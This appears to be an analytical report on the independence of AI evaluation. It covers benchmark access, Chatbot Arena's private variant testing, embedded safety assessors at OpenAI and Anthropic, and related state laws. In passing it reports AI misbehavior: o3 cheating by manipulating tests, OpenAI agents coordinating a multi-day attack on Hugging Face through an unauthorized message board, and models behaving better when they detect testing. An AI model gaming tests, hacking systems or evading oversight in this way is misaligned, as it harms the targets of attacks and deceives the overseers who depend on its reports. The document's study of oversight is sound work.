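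Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the corrected Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, although Anthropic had no access to the nonpublic problems. Any advantage OpenAI had was not enough to keep it ahead. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 nonpublic problems, including the last one that no AI had solved before. In September 2026 Epoch declared the tier saturated because it had become too easy to show which of the best models was stronger. When the tier launched 14 months earlier, the top score was about 5%.

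Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, said Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. The resemblance is impressive if Astra had never seen his solution, but less so if the problem was among those OpenAI could read, and henry's article doesn't say whether it was.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends funding evaluation outside the frontier companies, with strictly controlled held-out tests, and names Epoch as already doing some of this work. FrontierMath shows that an evaluator outside a company can still let that company own the test.

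*FrontierMath Erdős*, one of Epoch's newer benchmarks, has no answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems, which models must prove or disprove in Lean, and every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. A sponsor can't obtain the solutions early because nobody has them, and the fixed budget means it can't present a higher score from a more expensive run as the standard result. GPT-6 Astra, which had just saturated Tier 4, solved two of the problems.

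### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena (now called Arena), has no answer key at all. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

probability that model A beats model B = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B)).

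On the published scale, a model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests. Small rating differences therefore mean little to a user, but they can determine which company announces that it has the top model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena's practices favored a few large companies. They combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 contests from the live site and recorded the models' responses about their identity.

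Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this conflict of interest and said they began the study after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. Their co-authors included university researchers, among them Longpre and Kapoor, who had earlier proposed the safe harbor for outside testing.

The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google had tested 10. Meta had tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants, release one, and leave the other scores unpublished.

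For the Llama 4 launch, Meta entered a variant of Maverick in LMArena that was tuned for conversation and differed from the public release. The variant reached second place, but users found the version they could get disappointing. As with OpenAI's late changes to GPT-6.2 Astra, the verdict applied to a different version from the one released.

### Picking the best of 27

Publishing only the best of many scores is misleading even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score equals the variant's true rating plus a random error, because a limited number of people voted. The highest score will usually belong to a variant with a large positive error.

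If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that one score is less than x standard errors too high is Φ(x), the area under the curve to the left of x. The chance that all N scores stay below that level is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. For N = 27, this passes one half at x = 1.96, and the average of the highest error is about 2.0. Therefore

expected top score = true rating + 2.0 × standard error.

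Singh and colleagues entered their own models, whose 95% confidence intervals extended about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical variants would appear about 20 points better than it is. Most of this apparent gain comes from the first few tests.

| Private variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 |
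|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise if it can run the test twice and keep the better result. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

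Their simulation is less convincing. The paper's summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20. Arena pointed out that the size of the gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers assumed rather than measured on the leaderboard.

### How real variants differ from identical ones

Real variants differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly luck and partly real superiority. Suppose that the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 scores would then be about 28 points above the average variant's true rating, with 14 points coming from real superiority and 14 from luck. Arena has a point that private testing helps companies find their best models. But "best" here means the models Arena's voters like most, and a developer without private tests has to choose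 its entry without knowing which variant they prefer.

The errors are not fully independent either, because variants tested in the same week face similar voters and opponents. An error that raises all the scores together doesn't help one variant beat the others. If half of the variance in the errors were shared, the 20-point gain would fall to about 14. A company also doesn't have to release the variant with the top score. It may prefer one that writes better code or costs less to run, and some of Meta's 27 variants may have been intended for different purposes. Meta's private scores are unpublished, so outsiders can't calculate how much it gained.

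The number of votes matters most. If a model faces evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, and there are no ties, the standard error of its rating is roughly

347 ÷ √(number of votes).

The standard error is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and about 6 after 3,000. Arena calculated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes each adds around 11 points, close to the 14 given by the simple formula. Much of the disagreement about noise therefore depends on how many votes companies collect on each variant before choosing.

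Votes that arrive after the choice also reduce the error, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to new voters. Arena says the bias soon disappears for this reason. Arena is right about the long-run ranking, but companies announce their rank at launch, when the bias is largest.

### Who got the users' data

Each contest also gives a developer a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had received 29.7% in total, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Companies that serve their models through their own systems can collect every question sent to those models, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's system could request only 20% of the data from its contests.

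Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, Google and OpenAI each had a model in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones.

Arena objected that its own statistics put open models' share at 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The researchers' figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's count. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them. This is a legitimate reason, but the practice gives companies that are already ahead more data for improving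 their next model.

To estimate the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. They tested each copy against a Llama model on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the three copies scored nearly the same, and the one without Arena data did best.

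Arena replied that this test, a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge, was not the live leaderboard. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings closely match Arena's, but a match across many models doesn't guarantee that one model's gain on the test would carry over in full to the leaderboard. The experiment shows that Arena data can teach a model to do well on Arena-style questions, but not that Google, OpenAI or Meta used the data this way, or how many rating points they would have gained.

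Old data might help on the live site partly because some questions recur. In a sample of questions Cohere received, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

### Arena's defense and its new rules

Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many private variants as Arena's system could handle, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It also said that in early 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

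If this is accurate, the case isn't favoritism in the strict sense, since Arena wasn't choosing companies for their sympathy or personal ties. Singh and colleagues suggested that the problems may have built up through concessions to large developers. But a right to run many tests is of little use to a developer who doesn't know about it. The Cohere researchers said they learned of the practice only after questioning Arena in November 2024. Arena promised in reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy didn't make this clear.

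Arena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that this answer didn't address the main objection, that companies could choose which score the public saw. He added that the hidden scores would help people judge how well a developer was doing.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. With three identical variants and a standard error of 10, the expected excess would fall from 20 points to about 8, and readers could also see the two lower scores.

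Arena's preliminary plans were milder. It would clarify its policy on variants and mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Previously, Arena could announce a score at release if the model had received 2,000 votes since testing began.

The label would help in a case like Meta's. If 27 identical variants each received 2,000 test votes, the highest score would be about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would halve that error if Arena combined old and new votes, or remove it if Arena counted only the new ones. But a company that tested exactly 10 variants would get no label, though its launch-day score would still be about 12 points too high on average.

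## Safety organizations that test models by invitation

Safety organizations test whether a model would, for example, deceive the people supervising it or help an amateur attack a computer network. These questions are harder to score than a mathematics problem. Much of the evidence is in unreleased models, training records and employees' memories, so evaluators need the developer's cooperation. The best-known groups are METR and Apollo Research. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, do similar work.

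### How an invited evaluation works

The developer chooses the evaluators and the broad subject of their tests. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has used outside evaluators since GPT-4, when it began giving them early checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through development). For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long unsupervised tasks, deception, hacking, laboratory planning and scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend). The evaluators used their own methods and reached their own conclusions.

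OpenAI has relied on a small group of evaluators. Its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) mention the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs. The evaluators received early checkpoints of o3 and the final release candidates. OpenAI reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in the safety document that accompanies a model, so the company decides which ones appear.

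OpenAI pays some evaluators and compensates others with subsidized computing, according to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures. METR has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and credits for using them.

Invited testers often have little time. When OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, METR complained that it had less time to test them than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Low scores on tests for dangerous abilities are reassuring, so short testing periods tend to help the developer. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

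Apollo has a more basic objection to testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst failures could happen while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public gets it. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a tester can't examine just by sending the model questions, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of the model. Models may also recognize a test and behave better during it.

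In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month METR exercise on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't see what was redacted. Working with four companies at once made METR less dependent on any one of them, since a company that withdrew would have stood out.

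### Ties between evaluators and developers

Critics of invited testing say that evaluators and developers belong to the same social circles. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. Evaluators and company employees often know each other professionally and socially, and they think about the risks of AI in similar ways.

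Some of these ties are easy to document. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, had also worked there, called for outside auditors to get much deeper access to AI companies. His co-authors included three people from METR, two from Apollo and one from Transluce, organizations that would be obvious candidates for the work. The charity Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and later funded Apollo. This tie is weak because a donor who supported a company nine years ago has no obvious reason to protect it today.

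Joint research is a closer tie. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly tested training meant to prevent scheming, and studied how models behave when they detect that they are being observed and what preferences models develop during training. A group that helped develop a safety method may find it awkward to report later that the method failed.

Evaluators also want the newest models as tools for writing code and analyzing data, so losing access would affect more than one report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* accounts for this dependence when it rates evaluators' control over their resources. It treats a charitable grant as belonging to the evaluator for as long as the grant lasts, but it treats a company's free credits as giving only partial control, because the company can withdraw them.

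These ties support the description of an insider network, but they don't show that evaluators are lenient toward developers, and some suggest the opposite. Former employees know where to look for problems and can be a company's harshest critics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its terms for embedded assessors in November 2026, some of its former safety researchers called them unacceptable. People who join safety organizations also tend to believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which is more likely to make them overstate a danger than hide one.

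Shared beliefs can distort which risks evaluators study more easily than what they find. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture" in which evaluators look for rogue models and biological weapons but pay less attention to AI that wrongly rejects job applicants or benefit claims. Even if every report from such a group were accurate and critical, the public would still get a lopsided picture of the harms.

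### Findings that developers did not want

Evaluators reply that they have published unfavorable findings. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 tended to cheat by manipulating the tests. METR published this finding alongside a complaint about how much time OpenAI had allowed for testing.

In August 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate the hack, which lasted several days. OpenAI had already acknowledged the attack in July, but evidence that the agents had organized themselves made the incident look considerably worse than a single program malfunctioning.

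METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and reported that the company was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised fears that the leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people called for new regulation. Anthropic may have had mixed feelings about the report, since investors and customers could take the finding that alarmed regulators as evidence that Claude is very good at research.

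The o3 case is therefore the best test of a retention incentive, since it had no such benefit for OpenAI. OpenAI invited METR to test GPT-5 about four months later, and in November 2026 it chose METR as an embedded assessor. Companies evidently do invite back evaluators who embarrass them, at least when the evaluator is METR. Dropping the best-known evaluator after a critical report would have been news. A small group with a similar finding would have less protection, and outsiders might not notice if it wasn't invited back.

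Developers may keep inviting the same groups because skilled evaluators are scarce, but this practice also contributes to the scarcity. Groups build their skills partly by working with unreleased models, so newcomers who aren't invited miss some of the experience they need to get an invitation.

### The promises of September 2026 and Anthropic's deal with Accenture

The Hugging Face attack made outside testing a political issue. In September, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI soon followed, with Sam Altman saying on September 12 that it would give evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) described less specific plans. Outside groups would be able to assess models during training and might come into OpenAI's offices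 for the most sensitive work. OpenAI was talking to METR and Redwood Research but named no partner and set no terms of access.

Anthropic hired Accenture, a large consulting company, and agreed to pay it at least $1 billion over five years. The deal partly answers the complaint about an insider network, because Accenture has little to do with the small circle of AI safety organizations. But Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic instead, and already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In January, Accenture had bought Faculty, the London firm that leads its evaluation work.

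The average payment is at least $200 million a year. Suppose that a harsh report at the end of the first year made Anthropic five percentage points more likely to cancel the contract. With $800 million still to come, the report would cost Accenture, on average,

0.05 × $800 million = $40 million.

The $40 million is a small amount for Accenture, which has annual revenue of around $70 billion. But the report's writers work in an evaluation practice that may get most of its income from Anthropic, and the money would come out of that practice's budget. Accenture might also worry about its wider business with Claude. A nonprofit that accepts only free computing has far less money at stake, though access may matter more to it.

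Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal. It wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was itself paying Accenture because neither existed yet. The admission is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't reduce the incentive.

Kalkar and colleagues think that the dispute over publication, which Reuters reported in October, already threatens the independence of the new evaluations. Accenture knows Claude well as a customer but is new to evaluating it, so Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports may cover Accenture's. METR, which has less reason to please Anthropic, would have more freedom to publish.

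### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. Goodfire is a company that analyzes what happens inside AI models. Mowshowitz approved of the choices and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the program did not fulfill Altman's promise. Transluce agreed, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

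Each assessor has a defined subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. They will ask whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.

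OpenAI still sets these limits but has reduced its control over information within them. METR can choose its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, but only for the selected run. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This should discourage arbitrary refusals, because OpenAI can expect questions about them.

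Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to independent assessment.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Employees whom OpenAI leaves off the list therefore can't raise a problem quietly through Apollo, and they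 may have the most to tell. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A second rule covers what Apollo may publish from those conversations. If an engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can report this if it finds independent evidence, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and employees' mistakes, but readers who learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something can't tell whether it was a serious problem or a misunderstanding.

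**Choice of people and conflicts of interest.** OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who will access its most sensitive systems, but the power to reject individuals also gives it a new way to select its assessors. OpenAI could treat an assessor's past criticism, or a job at a competitor, as a conflict. Publishing the number of people rejected for each category of reason would show whether this happens, without naming anyone.

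The program's protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for conflict disclosures. Disclosure doesn't change who was chosen, so it helps with selection effects only indirectly. Readers can see how close the assessors are to the company and give the findings less weight, but nobody knows how much less.

OpenAI's protocols also include **cooling-off periods**, during which someone who has left one role can't take another that would create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends them for moves in both directions. Assessors have less reason to be gentle with OpenAI if they can't take a job there soon afterward, and barring recent OpenAI employees from becoming assessors keeps them from judging their former team's work. A period of three months would do little, while two years would remove most of the temptation but could keep good people out of a small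 profession.

Rules for individuals also don't prevent a developer from buying the whole evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an owner who has received one such approach may reasonably expect another. A possible payment of that size is a much stronger incentive than an invitation to test the next model.

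**Disputes.** Transluce must take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly. This limits any one manager's power to obstruct an assessment, but the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so no fully outside body settles disputes. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority independent of both sides, whose decisions would be binding.

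Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can read Transluce's text before publication and ask for the removal of trade secrets and other nonpublic information. Apollo says that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, but it can ask for the removal of evidence that supports a finding. Both assessors can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This is the strongest protection in the agreements because readers will trust a conclusion less if they know evidence is missing, which gives OpenAI a reason to leave the evidence in.

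One of the restrictions on Transluce is harder to defend. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Apollo had argued in September that some of the most severe risks arise from internal use. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but fail on the internal one, the public will learn only about the good results. The Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will get the complete findings.

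*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly accept such delays so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. This justification is weaker for findings about poor management, which criminals can't exploit. A delay can also mean that a critical report comes out after the model's launch, when most people have already formed an opinion.

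**Payment and renewal.** Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. That removes the most obvious reason for leniency. But the two organizations plan a larger assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and they have not yet settled the details. Transluce will therefore be negotiating with OpenAI for access it badly wants at about the time it writes its report. They could have avoided this by agreeing on the terms of the second assessment before the first began.

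*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended in September that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Continuous assessment under a long contract would weaken the incentive to withhold criticism in order to be retained, because an assessor who criticized the company would keep its access. OpenAI's program instead consists of separate projects, each of which the company can decline to repeat.

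### The evaluators' own standard

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025 through the AI Evaluator Forum. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the standard requires that evaluators have enough access to do the job, which means they can at least send a model any questions and ideally inspect its internals. They must also have enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time, and control over the scope and methods of their work and how they present their findings.

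By that standard, OpenAI's pilot is a clear improvement on Apollo's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lasted less than a week. The pilot's weakness is its scope, because OpenAI chose the broad subjects with the assessors' agreement, and an assessor who finds a more important problem outside those subjects needs permission to pursue it.

AEF-1 also has a conflict-of-interest rule that bars evaluators from working on a company in which they or an immediate family member directly own shares. The rule is a sensible minimum and easy to check, but it would not exclude someone who left the company last year, whose closest friends work there, or who hopes to be hired by it.

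Professional evaluators wrote much of AEF-1. Stosz works at Transluce, and two other authors, Charles Foster and Michael Chen, work at METR. They know from experience which restrictions ruin an evaluation, and most of the conditions impose duties on developers. But they have less reason to be strict about evaluators' own ties. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also points out that AEF-1 starts from an evaluator who already has enough access to be assessed. The standard therefore does not help groups that no developer has invited.

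### The case against evaluation on the developer's terms

Kalkar and colleagues object to testing by invitation even when the individual terms are good. They argue that as long as evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, those companies decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. An assessor embedded in a company has closer access to the evidence but also works in the company's building, on its equipment and to its schedule.

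They compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top grade, so the agencies had reason to be lenient. Investors relied on the grades, and many securities based on risky mortgages received grades they did not deserve.

Letting a company choose its evaluator can cause bias even if no evaluator goes easy on clients for money. Suppose three honest agencies differ randomly in strictness. The most lenient will be, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations more lenient than a typical agency, and a company that knows their records can hire it every time. The best of three private scores on Chatbot Arena is too high for the same reason.

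The comparison with banks fits Accenture better than METR. Rating agencies depended on fees from the banks they rated, whereas METR takes no fees for its evaluations and has published harsh findings. Unlike the banks, which needed a top grade to sell their products, AI developers don't yet need anyone's approval to sell theirs. The incentive would grow if laws or insurers began to require a favorable report.

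Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or fixes to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what else financial auditors can sell to their clients. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI would probably break this rule, because the job includes both finding faults and helping OpenAI fix them. Accenture would have to separate its evaluation practice from much of the rest of its business.

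The four critics have interests of their own. They belong to evaluation bodies, including Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and want the money and attention now going to catastrophic risks at a few large companies to reach evaluations of AI in workplaces, schools and public services, which are closer to their own work. Their argument about who pays rests on the history of credit ratings and doesn't depend on these interests. But their claim that the field's priorities are too narrow deserves the same scrutiny as a claim from METR that the priorities are right.

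### What the new laws require

Several American states have begun to regulate evaluators. Most of the laws concern independent verification organizations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The table is based on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
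| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | No authority named |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers every six months | Department of Commerce |

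California's SB 813 lets an organization earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want the designation must obtain it by 2028. The law could make qualified evaluators easier to recognize, but it doesn't require developers to hire one, and those that do still choose and pay the evaluator themselves. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

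Illinois went further by requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to get an independent outside audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year. Developers will then be unable to avoid scrutiny by inviting nobody. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law names no authority to designate them, so developers will presumably find their own. A developer could still hire the most lenient qualified firm if "financially independent" rules out only shareholdings and similar interests, but someone else will have to pay if it rules out any auditor who takes a fee from the company.

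Connecticut's pilot will approve up to five verification organizations. A company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence if sued. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a favorable verdict valuable, which is what corrupted credit ratings. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Evaluators could then publish criticism without fearing lawsuits from developers, but people harmed by a careless evaluation would also have trouble suing them.

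Europe already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to put them through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Constantin contrasted Anthropic's payments to Accenture with Europe's usual system for certifying products, in which certifiers have no commercial stake in the products they assess.

### Taking choice and payment away from developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund. A law would require AI companies to pay into it in advance, with fees scaled to how much evaluation their systems need. An oversight body would decide which organizations are qualified for which kinds of work. A separately governed administrator would then assign an evaluator to each company and pay the evaluator for completing stages of the work, regardless of its findings. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund.

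This would remove most of the retention incentive, because a developer could not end an evaluator's income or refuse its next visit. It would also stop developers from choosing sympathetic evaluators. To limit information control, evaluators would record in advance what evidence they need, and the arbitration authority would settle any objection. If a developer still withheld something, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer can benefit from hiding evidence, because an evaluator that sees no problem may report that there is none.

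The fund would reserve some money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. Invited testing lacks replication more than anything else. When METR and Apollo study different questions at OpenAI, nobody learns whether another competent group would have reached the same conclusions.

Parts of the design already exist elsewhere. Public companies in the United States pay a compulsory fee that supports the board overseeing their auditors. Meta financed its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on the company to add more, so a trust still leaves some dependence if contributions are voluntary.

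A pooled fund has weaknesses too, because companies or politicians could try to influence who is appointed to run it. Assigning evaluators impartially also does less good when there are few to choose from. If only five groups can examine a frontier model and their staff share friends, funders and beliefs, the administrator will be choosing among members of the same network. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside money to train new entrants, but they acknowledge that neither the standards nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet. Embedded assessors could start work in 2026 only because developers could invite them without waiting for such a system to be built.

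Another of their proposals could reveal whether evaluators are biased. Forensic laboratories sometimes receive simulated cases mixed in with real ones, so that examiners don't know when they are being tested. An administrator could do the same with AI evaluators by preparing models with known faults, such as a habit of concealing errors, and sending copies to several groups. Some groups would believe their copy came from a developer that regularly gives them access, and others that it came from one that never has. If the groups reported fewer faults in models from the familiar developer, the relationship would be the likely cause. Detecting a modest difference would take dozens of trials, and the faults would have to be realistic enough to fool specialists.

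## Models released only to selected partners

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted several finished models to selected organizations for days, weeks or months, mainly because the models had become very good at finding security flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Most of the recipients were customers rather than reviewers, but until other people got a model, its recipients were among the few who could tell whether the developer had described it accurately.

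| Announced | Model | Recipients | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, rising to about 200 in June | Anthropic |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | About 20 organizations | OpenAI and the US government |
| June 26 | Claude Mythos 5, after a two-week ban | More than 100 US institutions | US Commerce Department |
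| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | "A limited set of organizations" | OpenAI |

### Terms and criteria

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and mentioned more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Partners had to use Mythos Preview for defensive work, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with each other where they could. They got up to $100 million in free usage between them, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally.

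On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Choosing partners by the harm an attack could cause is sensible, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied this criterion without knowing who asked for access and who got it. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, for example, reported that a few Indian organizations had joined but could not name them.

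OpenAI relied more on applications. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders whose identity and work OpenAI had verified got a version that refused fewer security requests. A smaller group, vetted more strictly, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version. These users accepted monitoring and limits on what they could use the model for, and from June 1 individuals among them had to turn on stronger account security. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable, so outsiders could learn a good deal about it from ordinary GPT-5.5, whereas Mythos Preview had no public version they could study.

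OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 and that OpenAI did not name them. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites Bloomberg's count of 20 customers on Amazon's cloud service, so the total may have been higher. When testers announced in July that they had had access to Sol, they disclosed information that OpenAI had not.

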